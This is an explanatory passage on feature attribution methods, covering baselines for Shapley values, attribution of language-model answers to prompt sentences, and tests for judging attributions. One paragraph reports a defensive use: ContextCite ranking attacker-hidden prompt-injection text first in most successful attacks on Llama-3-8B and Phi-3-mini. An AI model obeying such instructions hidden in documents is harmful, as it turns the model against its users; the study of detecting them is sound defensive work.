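Taufiq and colleagues measured this trade-off with two features that had a correlation of 0.85 and a function that used only the first. The region used by their method held about 99.9% of the data. Over 500 cases, the unused feature got the larger score in 4% under their method, in more than 30% under conditional removal and in none under marginal removal. They then tried a function that was the same inside the region but different outside it. The unused feature now got the larger score in about 10% of cases under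 their method and in more than half under marginal removal. Their method's scores still explain the original function, but only its behaviour within the region.

### How far the scores can move

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove limits on how much scores can change when the input or the model changes slightly. Suppose that a model's output never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs. With a fixed baseline or marginal removal, the Shapley values for M features then satisfy

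change in scores ≤ 2√M × L × distance between the inputs,

where the change is the straight-line distance between the two lists of scores. A smoother model has a smaller L and therefore a tighter limit. In their experiments with wine-quality data, Lin and colleagues found that a training penalty on large weights, which encourages smoothness, made the scores more stable under all three kinds of removal.

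Conditional removal replaces L with L + 2BC. B is the output's largest possible magnitude, and C limits how quickly the distribution of the removed features can change as the kept features change. C is zero if all the features are independent. For two standardised, normally distributed features, Lin and colleagues' formula gives a C of about 0.6 at a correlation of 0.5 and 5 at a correlation of 0.99. Two almost identical applicants may therefore get quite different conditional scores when features nearly determine one another.

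If the model changes and the input stays the same, conditional removal has the advantage. The limit is then 2√M times the largest difference between the two models' outputs. That difference is taken over all possible inputs for a fixed baseline or marginal removal, but only over realistic inputs for conditional removal. The lender's two networks agree on all realistic applicants, so their exact conditional scores must be the same. With the all-zero baseline, their outputs differ by up to 6 points, so the limit is 2√3 × 6, or about 20.8, while the actual change was about 4.2. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their limits are often far too loose because they cover the worst case.

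They also prove a bound that depends on how many masked inputs are realistic. Suppose two classifiers give the same probabilities for all realistic inputs, and 90% of the masked inputs for a set S are realistic. The two values of v(S) can then differ by at most 0.1, because the classifiers can disagree only on the other 10%, and by at most 1 on each of those inputs. If none of the masked inputs is realistic, agreement on realistic inputs places no limit on the difference. Someone who prefers marginal removal can therefore reduce the risk by choosing baselines that combine plausibly with the input they want to explain.

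## How are words and passages switched off in language models?

Deleting a sentence from a prompt is an easy way to switch it off, because the remaining text is still a prompt. But the on/off scheme needs a number to explain, and a language model returns text. Before running any trials, someone has to decide which number to use, how much text each switch controls, and what happens to text that is off.

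### Turning an answer into a number

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. To explain an answer, researchers usually remove part of the prompt and recalculate the probability of the answer's original wording, without having the model write a new answer.

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its probability is 0.36. If deleting a sentence lowers the second token's probability to 0.1, the answer's probability falls to 0.045. The sentence's effect is then 2.1 in log-probability. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which makes the effect 2.5. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the average log-probability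 per token, which makes it only 0.7. Readers therefore need to know the scale to interpret a sentence's score.

When the answer's wording is held fixed, a passage can seem important only because it affects phrasing. For example, if deleting a sentence makes the model write "92 percent" instead of "92%", the original answer becomes less probable even though the fact is the same. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, therefore judge passages by whether the model still answers correctly.

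The credit a document gets for a sentence also depends on what comes earlier in the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." To explain the second sentence, their method calculates its probability given the first. The first sentence already contains the birth year, so the document that supplied it may get almost no credit for the age.

### How much text should one switch control?

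A switch can control a token, a word, a sentence or a whole retrieved passage. Larger units need fewer switches and are easier to remove cleanly, but they give less detail. In TyDi QA, one of the datasets that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used, the context is a Wikipedia article with 166 sentences on average and up to 872. Giving each word its own switch would take thousands of switches.

They also tried scoring individual words on shorter texts, but the additive scores predicted the effects of removal less accurately than they did for sentences. They suggest this is because an answer may depend on many words at once, and because words depend on each other more than sentences do.

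Even switching whole sentences may not fully separate their effects from those of other text. For HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from several documents, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed a document's title only when all of the document's sentences were switched off, so some of the title's effect could end up in the sentences' scores.

### Deleting, masking and replacing

| Method | Grammar | Position | Meaning |
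|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | May join words that don't fit together | Later words move forward | The remaining words may mean something new |
| Mask token or other placeholder | Leaves a visible gap | Other words stay in place | The gap reveals that something is missing |
| Zero embedding | Leaves a gap that matches no real token | Other words stay in place | Depends on how the network responds to zeros |
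| Plausible replacement | Usually intact | Stays the same if the lengths match | Adds information of its own |

An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the network, so setting it to zero requires access to the model's internals. Using a placeholder doesn't, but a placeholder that is common in one model's training may be absent from another's. BERT learned language by filling in masked words, while models that learned only by predicting the next word were usually trained without a mask token. For Llama-3.1, Sridhar and colleagues used the made-up string "UNKWORDS", which isn't normal English either.

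Kang and colleagues use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", from a film review. Deletion and a placeholder turn it into the following:

| Switched off | Deletion | Placeholder |
|---|---|---|
| "never" | Her acting fails to impress | Her acting ____ fails to impress |
| "fails" | Her acting never to impress | Her acting never ____ to impress |
| Both | Her acting to impress | Her acting ____ ____ to impress |

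Deleting "never" leaves a grammatical sentence with the opposite meaning. Replacing it with a placeholder leaves room for "never", "often" or "sometimes", but Kang and colleagues report that this also changes the classifier's output from positive to negative. Deleting "fails" makes the sentence ungrammatical, while a placeholder at least keeps a space for a verb.

Deleting a whole sentence can also change the meaning of the sentences that remain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider the text "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." If we delete the second sentence, "He" refers to John. The deletion removes a fact about Charlie and adds a false claim about John, so the score for Charlie's sentence includes both effects.

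Replacing a word with a plausible alternative avoids broken grammar, but the word's score then depends on the alternative chosen. In Lu's review, "plot is fun but confusing", replacing "confusing" with "brief" left a 3% probability of a negative label, while replacing it with "vague" left 71%. If the original probability were 95%, "confusing" would score 92 percentage points when compared with "brief" and 24 when compared with "vague". Averaging over many random replacements consistently ranked "confusing" and "fun" as the most influential words, but it usually misplaced "plot" and "but" relative to Lu's reference ranking.

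Irrelevant filler can also affect a model's output. *The Intrusion Pathway*, a November 2026 study of how unrelated text affects language models, puts sentences such as "Computers are useful" before the prompt "The capital of Germany is". These sentences add no evidence about the capital, but the study finds that they can lower the model's support for the right answer. Someone who replaces a passage with unrelated text may therefore be measuring the filler's effect as well as the passage's.

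### ContextCite

ContextCite applies LIME's kind of regression to the documents in a prompt:

1. Give each sentence of the documents a switch. The user's question always stays on.
2. Flip a fair coin for each sentence, delete the ones that are off, and calculate the log-odds of the original answer. Repeat this for 32 to 256 trials.
3. Fit an additive formula to the log-odds. Every trial has the same weight, and Lasso pushes most of the scores to zero.

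In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. ContextCite needed only 32 trials to find the two sentences that were mainly responsible. Removing both lowered the log-odds of the answer by about the sum of the drops from removing each one alone, so an additive formula described this answer well.

Thirty-two trials can be enough to estimate 98 unknown scores because most of the scores are close to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a theorem under which the number of trials needed grows in proportion to k × log(M), where k is the number of sentences that matter and M is the total number. If k stays the same, going from 100 sentences to 1,000 requires only 1.5 times as many trials. An answer that draws on dozens of sentences needs many more trials.

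Because each sentence is kept or dropped by a coin flip, a typical trial keeps only about half of the input, as in LIME's image software. A score therefore describes what a sentence adds to a text with about half its sentences missing. With all trials weighted equally, the scores approximate Banzhaf values, except that Lasso shrinks them.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. They deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the answer's log-probability fell. They also deleted random sets of sentences and used a rank correlation, called the linear datamodeling score, to measure how well the scores predicted the order of the resulting probabilities. With 32 trials, ContextCite matched or beat methods based on attention weights, gradients, text similarity and deleting one sentence at a time. The sentences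 it scored highest were also more influential than those Kernel SHAP scored highest, especially with few trials.

When Trinh and colleagues repeated the second test with Llama-3-8B, ContextCite's correlations were 0.97 on TyDi QA, 0.94 on news summaries and 0.87 on HotpotQA. The correlations for AttriBoT, a fast approximation of deleting one passage at a time, were 0.88, 0.85 and 0.76. Trinh and colleagues point out that this test favours ContextCite, because the test and ContextCite both involve predicting the effects of random deletions.

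A more practical test used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document. ContextCite ranked the hidden text first in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. On Phi-3-mini, a smaller model, it did so in 90% of handwritten attacks and 85% of computer-optimised ones, though each set had only about 20 examples. In one of the misses, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a town in New York, and ContextCite traced the refusal to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. The model refused even without the attacker's text, so ContextCite had probably found the real cause.

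The main drawback is computing time, since 32 trials take about 32 times as much computation as the original answer. The trials can run in parallel, and the same trials can be reused for every sentence of the answer.

### When words matter in combination

Negation is a problem for additive scores. Suppose a classifier gives "Her acting never fails to impress" these scores, where positive numbers mean praise:

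| Words on | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither "never" nor "fails" | 0 |
| "never" only | −1 |
| "fails" only | −2 |
| Both | 3 |

The Shapley values are +2 for "never" and +1 for "fails". A reader would conclude that both words count as praise, although each lowers the score when the other is absent. An explanation with a term for the pair would give −1 to "never", −2 to "fails" and +6 to their interaction.

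The difficulty is finding the pairs that matter. A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, avoids checking them one by one. It writes the value function as

v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S∩T| F(T), summed over all sets of words T,

where |S∩T| is the number of words in T that are on. In the example, F is 0 for the empty set, −1 for "never", −0.5 for "fails" and 1.5 for the pair, so the pair has the largest coefficient.

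SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients are large. It arranges its trials so that each calculation returns the sum of many coefficients, and a large sum usually comes from the coefficient of a single set. It then repeats the trials with certain switches reversed. A coefficient changes sign if an odd number of those switches belong to its set, so the pattern of sign changes identifies the words involved. SPEX uses an error-correcting code from telecommunications to choose which switches to reverse, so it can identify the set even if some signs are wrong.

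Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two question-answering datasets, replacing removed text with a placeholder. For long inputs, SPEX predicted the model's output on new masked texts up to 20% better than additive methods. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the group of three that SPEX rated most important matched exactly the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

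SHAP and SPEX gave different explanations for a mistake by GPT-4o mini on an altered version of the trolley problem. In this version, the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model still rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the mistake to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found that the combination of those two words with "pulling" and "lever" contributed to it, which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. SPEX's explanation is more informative, but it is an interpretation of one example.

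SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 features, which is too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces this by about a factor of ten. Butler and colleagues noticed that important combinations tend to contain smaller important ones. If three words matter together, for example, some of the pairs among them usually matter too. In their samples, when a combination was among the most important, on average more than 80% of the combinations formed by removing one of its features were as well.

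Decision trees suit this structure because they add one condition at a time, such as checking whether "never" is on and then whether "fails" is on. ProxySPEX runs the language model on randomly masked inputs, trains a series of small trees to predict the outputs, and calculates the coefficients F(T) directly from the trees. About 200 coefficients kept nearly all of the trees' accuracy.

Across four datasets, ProxySPEX predicted outputs about 15% to 25% better than an additive formula fitted with Lasso. ProxySPEX kept improving with more trials, while the additive formula stopped improving. This is good evidence that combinations matter in these tasks and that the additive formula's errors weren't just due to too few trials. The finding also fits ContextCite's results, which were weakest on HotpotQA, where answers require several facts.

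The extra accuracy still takes many trials. In their largest experiments, Butler and colleagues used 8 × M × log₂(M) trials, or 16,384 for a text of 256 words (M = 256). ProxySPEX also does worse when a large combination matters but its smaller parts don't. A list of 200 combinations is also much harder to read than a few highlighted sentences.

### When two passages say the same thing

Repetition causes the opposite problem to negation. If two passages both state the answer, deleting them one at a time gives both a score of zero, as in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's "1 OR 1" example.

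Suppose a piece of information is repeated, and the output is 1 if at least one copy is on and 0 otherwise. With two copies, Shapley values and an equal-weight regression like ContextCite's but without Lasso both give each copy ½. With four copies, Shapley values give each copy ¼, but the regression gives each ⅛, so its scores add up to ½ instead of 1. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected repeated information to be a weak point of their method, and recommend checking the scores on trials that weren't used to fit them.

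Real documents often repeat the same fact. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined questions about long reports and papers. In one report, the share of voters who had seen more "mudslinging" than in past elections appeared in two charts and two sentences. For 19.5% of questions in the main sample, a required fact appeared somewhere other than the place the dataset listed as the source. A human review suggested the true figure was closer to a third.

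They then took questions that a model had answered correctly and covered either the listed source or every known copy of the fact. The table shows how often the answer stayed correct:

| Model | Listed source covered | All known copies covered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76.0% | 20.0% |

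Across the four models, for 41% to 56% of the answers, covering one source made no difference but covering all the copies made the answer wrong. The experiment used only 25 to 32 questions per model, and Yuan and colleagues chose inputs that contained a copy, so these percentages don't apply to documents in general.

ContextCite divided the credit among the copies, as expected from the arithmetic. The listed source got about a third of the score it got without copies, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. All the copies together got about as much as a single source normally does. A user who looked only at the top five passages could easily miss a fact the answer depended on. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) also reports failures of one-at-a-time scoring in experiments that deliberately added near-duplicate passages.

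One remedy is to switch all the copies of a fact on or off together. Yuan and colleagues had a model search for the copies, and covering the ones it found reduced the share of answers that stayed correct to between 32% and 38% for the three open models. This method can show that an answer depends on a fact, but not which copy the model used, because the output may be the same whichever copy remains.

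### When the model already knows the answer

A model may also have learned the information in a passage during training, and deleting the passage from the prompt doesn't remove that knowledge. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a documentation page that correctly says a command works in an older version of a programming library. If the model learned this during training, deleting the page hardly changes the answer, so the page gets a low score even though it supports the answer.

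To test this, Trinh and colleagues compared models before and after extra training on cybersecurity documents. The scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, which all measure changes in the answer's probability, shifted downwards after the training, and the rankings changed too. They also adapted four methods to guess whether each passage came from the training documents or was new to the model. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for random guessing.

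They regard the lower scores as a failure, because the passage supports the answer just as well as before. For Cohen-Wang and colleagues, however, an attribution score measures whether a passage caused the answer, so a passage the model didn't need should score low. Both positions are reasonable, but someone who wants to know whether a document supports a claim should read the document, since a low score doesn't mean that it fails to support the claim.

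The scores are also poor at showing whether a claim came from a passage or from the model's memory. *Cited but Unused* (2026) measured this with AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Deleting one passage at a time scored 0.541 to 0.667 across six models. ContextCite, with 64 trials per claim on one of the models, scored 0.507. Removing all the passages at once avoids the problem of duplicates in the prompt, but only raised the range to 0.619 to 0.751.

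## Can a test show which baseline is better?

Telnoff and colleagues graded explanations of scanned pages by hiding the top-ranked patches and recording how the classifier's confidence changed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did much the same with sentences. A tester who hides a feature has to put something in its place, so the test needs a baseline of its own. This is a problem for anyone who wants to choose a baseline by making one explanation with each and keeping the baseline whose top-ranked features matter most to the model.

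### Deletion and insertion

The form that became standard for image classifiers comes from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*. Their deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels by attribution score, highest first.
2. Replace the first few with a filler and run the classifier again.
3. Continue down the ranking until only filler is left, recording the probability of the original class each time.
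4. Plot that probability against the share of pixels removed, and measure the area under the curve.

A small area is good because it means the probability fell quickly. The insertion test starts with a picture made of filler and restores the original pixels, again from the top of the ranking, so a large area is good.

Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour as the filler for deletion and a blurred copy of the picture for insertion. An oval region inserted on a plain canvas has sharp edges that may lead the classifier to label it a balloon, and blurring avoids such edges. Blurring works badly for deletion because a good classifier can often infer a small region's missing detail from its surroundings. These practical reasons don't show that either filler is the right comparison for a reader.

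The two tests can also favour different explanations. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharply focused maps do better at deletion and spread-out maps at insertion. It prefers deletion, which starts from the real picture, while its version of insertion starts from a black one.

### The test has a baseline too

The loan model shows how the filler can decide the result. Income has the highest score with the all-zero baseline, but the job has the highest with the earlier baseline of (3, 1, 0). We can run the deletion test on both rankings, using each baseline in turn as the filler:

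| Ranking | Outputs, zeros as filler | Average | Outputs, (3, 1, 0) as filler | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, job, debt (from the zero baseline) | 4, 4, 10 | 6.0 | 13, 10, 13 | 12.0 |
| Job, income, debt (from the baseline (3, 1, 0)) | 12, 4, 10 | 8.7 | 12, 10, 13 | 11.7 |

Lower averages are better, so the best ranking under each test baseline is the one produced with that baseline. The same rankings do best in the insertion test.

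In a linear model, no ranking can score better on the test than the ranking by Shapley values computed with the test's filler, r, as the baseline. Replacing feature i with r_i lowers the output by w_i(x_i − r_i), where w_i is the feature's coefficient, and this is also its Shapley value for the baseline r. Replaced features stay replaced, so replacing the features with the largest Shapley values first gives the lowest curve.

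*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) proves that when the filler is zero, Integrated Gradients, occlusion, RISE and slope times value all give the best possible order. It also states that plain slopes are optimal when the test adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a pixel. The sign seems to be wrong, because such noise is positive on average. Adding it where the coefficient is largest therefore raises the output most, which is the worst first step in a deletion test. The paper's broader point still holds, because the best order under added noise depends only on the coefficients, while under zeros it also depends on the pixel values.

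The same problem arises with language models. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) discusses Value Zeroing, a method that zeroes features and measures the change in the prediction. In theory, this method should get the best possible score on deletion and insertion tests that track the predicted probability, because it directly measures the same effect. The paper instead counts how often the predicted class flips, which may weaken this advantage.

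### Two early comparisons of baselines

Sturmfels and colleagues tried to compare image baselines this way in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. They explained 1,000 correctly classified photographs with each baseline, then replaced the top-ranked pixels with either the average colour or a blurred version. Uniform noise and real training images did better than most of the other baselines. The blurred baseline did as well as those two when the test also blurred the pixels. They wondered whether uniform noise would do even better if the test replaced pixels with noise, but did not test this.

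They also covered a box around the centre of mass of the scores, because when single pixels are removed, their neighbours still reveal much of what is missing. In this test, all the baselines performed about the same, and only slightly better than random scores. The centre of mass of random scores lies in the middle of the image, where objects in photographs tend to be.

Haug, Zürn and colleagues (*On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, 2021) did a similar study on tabular data. They combined six baselines with four methods (Kernel SHAP, Deep SHAP, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients) on five datasets, including spam emails, card fraud and criminal reoffending. They replaced the top-ranked features with random noise and measured how far the F1 score fell. The F1 score is a measure of accuracy that allows for classes of unequal size.

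No baseline was best everywhere. On average, constant values, blurring, Gaussian noise and samples from the training data gave competitive results. Uniform noise and the maximum-distance baseline often did little or no better than a random ranking, although uniform noise had done well on photographs. Haug and colleagues suggest that baselines work better the more closely they follow the data. Constants may have done well for the same reason, since the researchers had standardised the continuous columns, which makes zero the average of each.

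These studies are now mostly of historical interest. They showed that the baseline affects test results, but because they used only one or two fillers, they couldn't distinguish a good baseline from one that happened to suit the test.

### Changing only the filler

Later researchers kept the explanations fixed and varied the test. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, compared three methods on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Lower scores are better:

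| Method | Noise as filler | Blur as filler |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Slopes | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

Changing the filler moves relevance propagation from last place to first. Both fillers are common in published work, so a researcher could report whichever one suits a favoured method without raising suspicion. Wickstrøm and colleagues treat this as an attack on the evaluation, in which the attacker searches acceptable settings for the one that gives the chosen method the largest lead. They propose ranking methods across many settings as a partial defence.

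*Back to the Baseline*, dated June 2024 but posted online in December 2025, is a much larger study of the same problem. Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 classifier, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Across their experiments they used 11 fillers:

- zeros, a random colour, the dataset's average colour, its median colour, or the picture's own average colour
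- uniform or normally distributed noise
- the picture's own pixels, shuffled across the whole picture or only locally
- the picture with either the strengths or the positions of its wave patterns scrambled.

The deletion test's ranking of attribution methods changed so much with the filler, the value that replaces deleted features, that Picard and colleagues consider the test unreliable for comparing methods. The rankings were equally unstable for a vision transformer, in an experiment with nine fillers and 6,000 explanations.

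Insertion rankings for ResNet50 were much more stable. To find out why, Picard and colleagues used the network's internal representation to measure how far each masked picture was from its nearest training example. On average, about 80% of the insertion score came from pictures unlike the training data, while most of the deletion score came from pictures closer to it. An insertion test starts with a picture that is all filler, so a method can score well by quickly bringing the picture closer to the training data. The stable ranking may therefore reflect how the network responds to pictures unlike its training data more than how well the explanations describe its ordinary behaviour.

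Researchers disagree about whether combining the tests helps. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Bluecher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) reports consistent rankings across 40 ways of hiding pixels, using a measure that subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score. Picard and colleagues applied this measure to 12 methods and 10 fillers and again got unstable rankings. They think the earlier study lacked fillers that remove a lot of information.

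A wide enough gap between methods can survive a change of filler. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, trained a network called Ra-NEM to produce explanations that do well on these very tests. On ConvNeXt, an image classifier, the insertion score minus the deletion score was:

| Method | Noise | Zeros | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 |
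| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 |

The three methods rank in the same order with every filler, although Ra-NEM's lead over RISE shrinks from 0.199 with zeros to 0.063 with blur. But Ra-NEM was trained with all three kinds of filler, and a ranking of three methods can change in far fewer ways than a ranking of fifteen. Ra-NEM also came only fifth on another classifier, VGG16.

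### What would a good filler be?

Picard and colleagues propose two main criteria for a filler. It should remove information, which they measure by how far the network's raw outputs shrink, and it should keep the picture reasonably similar to the training data. None of the existing fillers did both well, and those that removed more information also made the pictures less like the training data.

They add three requirements. First, the model should give every class nearly the same raw output when a picture is made entirely of filler. Most existing fillers failed this check because ResNet50 confidently assigned a class to them.

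The filler also shouldn't depend on the picture. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a generative model that fills in the hidden areas would replace hidden snow with more snow, and the evidence would remain. In another example, a scattered random mask and a more structured one led to nearly the same reconstructed picture, so a deletion test would give similar scores to the rankings that produced them.

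The baseline should depend on the network, because a network may have learned to associate a grey square with something even if the square looks empty to a person.

They generate their own filler image separately for each network. An optimiser starts from the average strength of each wave pattern in the dataset and shifts the patterns until the activity entering the network's last layer is as close to zero as possible. If that activity were exactly zero, only the last layer's constant terms would affect the output. In their tests, this filler gave a better balance between removing information and keeping pictures familiar than existing fillers did.

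This is a reasonable way to choose a filler, but it doesn't remove the circularity. Someone could use the generated image as the Integrated Gradients baseline and gain the same kind of advantage that zeros gave in the loan example. The optimiser may also miss the best image, as Picard and colleagues acknowledge. And a better balance on their two criteria doesn't show that the resulting ranking of methods is correct, since nobody has a correct ranking to check it against.

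### Removing features and retraining

Accuracy may fall because important pixels are missing or because the altered picture is unlike those the network was trained on. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tried to separate these causes with a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). They replaced each picture's top-ranked pixels with the average colour, in both the training and the test data, and trained a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures. If the replaced pixels were informative, the new network should be less accurate.

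Removing 90% of the pixels at random cut the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network trained on the altered pictures reached 63.53%. So most of the original network's drop in accuracy came from the pictures being unlike its training data. Someone using a deletion test without retraining would have attributed the drop to the loss of the information in those pixels.

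Hooker and colleagues showed the same thing with an artificial dataset in which they knew that only 4 of the 16 features were informative. They deliberately ranked those 4 last. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly as features were removed, which made the worst possible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until the 12 useless features were gone.

On three large image collections, plain slopes and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline both did worse than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine explanations of many noisy copies of a picture, did far better. Few people could repeat the study for every baseline they want to try, because it required training five networks on each of 540 altered datasets.

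Correlated features can make a correct explanation fail this test. In the earlier example with two features that are always equal, the model is f = x₁, and marginal removal rightly gives x₁ all the credit. If we remove x₁ and retrain, the new model can use x₂ and be just as accurate, so x₁ seems not to matter. Sturmfels and colleagues raise this objection and connect it to the dispute over whether explanations should be true to the model or to the data. Hooker and colleagues accept that accuracy may not fall until every copy of the information is gone. They recommend testing at several levels of removal and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy. Such a drop may reveal that copies exist, but it can't identify which one the original model used.

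Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, take the objection further. Suppose the label is the result of the first of two coin flips. A ranking that always puts the first flip on top scores perfectly under ROAR, even if it was made without looking at any model. ROAR measures which features carry information about the label, and a particular model may not use those features.

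The shape of the removed area also affects accuracy after retraining. On photographs of birds, Song and colleagues removed half of each picture at random and retrained. Accuracy was 71% when they removed scattered pixels and 28% when they removed one rectangle. Neither choice used any information about a model, but a single rectangle is more likely to hide the whole bird. Blurring an attribution map makes its top-ranked pixels clump together. It can't add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. The effect of shape may explain part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which tended to remove whole objects.

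The outline of a removed area can also reveal the answer. If a test removes exactly the pixels of a bird, the hole is shaped like a bird. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that such leaks strongly affected test results. Their alternative, ROAD (Remove and Debias), reduces the leak and cuts computation by up to 99% by avoiding retraining. But blurring a map still usually improves its ROAD result, as it did in 78 of Song and colleagues' 81 comparisons. Researchers still rely on these tests. For example, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) supports its new method with insertion, deletion and ROAD scores.

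### Models with a planted answer

Another approach is to build a case in which the tester already knows what the model relies on. Sturmfels and colleagues used a version of MNIST with a patch in the top left corner of every picture. The patch's brightness is 255 × y/9, where y is the digit, so it is black for 0, white for 9 and grey for the rest. A network trained on these pictures was more than 99% accurate, and removing the patch from the test pictures confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. An explanation that highlighted only the handwritten digit would therefore have been wrong. Expected Gradients, with training pictures as baselines, highlighted the corner.

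Such a test can show that a baseline is bad. The patch for the digit 0 is black, so Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives it a score of zero, however much the network depends on it. Averaging over training pictures as baselines avoids this, because most of them have a brighter patch.

But the planted patch shows only where some of the credit should go, not how much. In the loan example, we know the whole formula, yet the all-zero, typical and approved-borrower baselines give three different but correct explanations. We can therefore use a known answer to rule out a baseline that hides an important feature, but not to choose between baselines that correspond to different questions. Success on a planted patch also doesn't guarantee success on subtler features, such as combinations of pixels.

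Planted features can also mislead a tester. A common check compares a method's maps for a trained network and for one with random weights, on the assumption that a good method should give different maps. Sturmfels and colleagues made another set of digit images in which noise scattered over the whole image encodes the class. The maps for the trained and random networks looked alike, even though the method was working correctly.

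In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) created artificial birds whose parts can be removed individually. A tester can compare a bird with the same bird without its beak, instead of covering the beak with a grey square. This avoids much of the trouble with fillers, but it requires pictures that someone can redraw. Removing the beak is also only one possible comparison, since the tester could replace it with a different beak.

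### Why a convincing picture is weak evidence

Choosing the baseline whose map looks best assumes that the model uses the same evidence a person would, because people usually judge a map by whether it highlights the object named in the label. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a car partly from the road beneath it. An explanation that correctly highlighted the road would score lower if the tester compared it with a box drawn around the car. Researchers still make such comparisons, including in the 2026 paper on Spectral Integrated Gradients.

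For the digits with the corner patch, Sturmfels and colleagues compared the Expected Gradients map with the slightly smoothed output of a simple edge detector. The edge detector's output looks like the better explanation because it traces the handwritten digit, but it doesn't use the network. Someone who tried several baselines and kept the most natural-looking map could easily discard the one that showed the network was classifying the digits by the corner patch.

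## Which comparison suits the person asking for the explanation?

If tests can't determine the baseline, it may be possible to choose one based on the reader's question. A student who gets a B+ from automatic grading software probably wants to know what kept the work from an A−. Merrick and Taly (2019) use this example in *The Explanation Game* to argue that the person asking should choose the comparison deliberately. Here, the comparison should be with submissions that got an A−, rather than with all submissions. The software then calculates Shapley values against individual submissions from this reference distribution and summarises the results.

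Kumar and colleagues cite a 2019 review by Tim Miller, who found that people explain things to each other by contrasting them with alternatives, an idea he credits to Peter Lipton's 1990 work. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) largely assumes that anyone requesting an explanation has some other outcome in mind, but calls the reference distribution the hardest part to settle.

Merrick and Taly tried their approach on a model trained on Lending Club data. It gave a high-income borrower a default risk of 0.28, which was too high for a lender that accepts 15% of applications. Positive scores raise the predicted risk:

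| Compared with | Average risk | Recently opened accounts | Address | Debt-to-income ratio | Credit score | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applicants | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Recently opened accounts rank first in both rows, but the first row doesn't show that the last three features mattered. The rows differ partly because accepted applicants are the safest 15%, which leaves a larger gap to explain. By the logic of the grading example, the better comparison would be with applicants who barely qualified for a loan.

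If the person asking has no particular group in mind, Merrick and Taly calculate the scores against many individual people and sort the results into clusters. In one example, they explained why a well-educated person had a low predicted chance of earning over $50,000. On average, marital status scored −0.10 and no other feature scored below −0.04. But in a cluster with 4% of the comparisons, capital gains scored −0.70, and in another with 2%, education scored −0.47. The person asking can then pick the cluster that fits their question.

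Small comparison samples can also make scores imprecise. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, the hour of the day scored −10 on average against 100 random comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval was 0 to 5.1. A lender who compares applicants with a sample from a narrow group should therefore report an interval too.

### What people treat as normal

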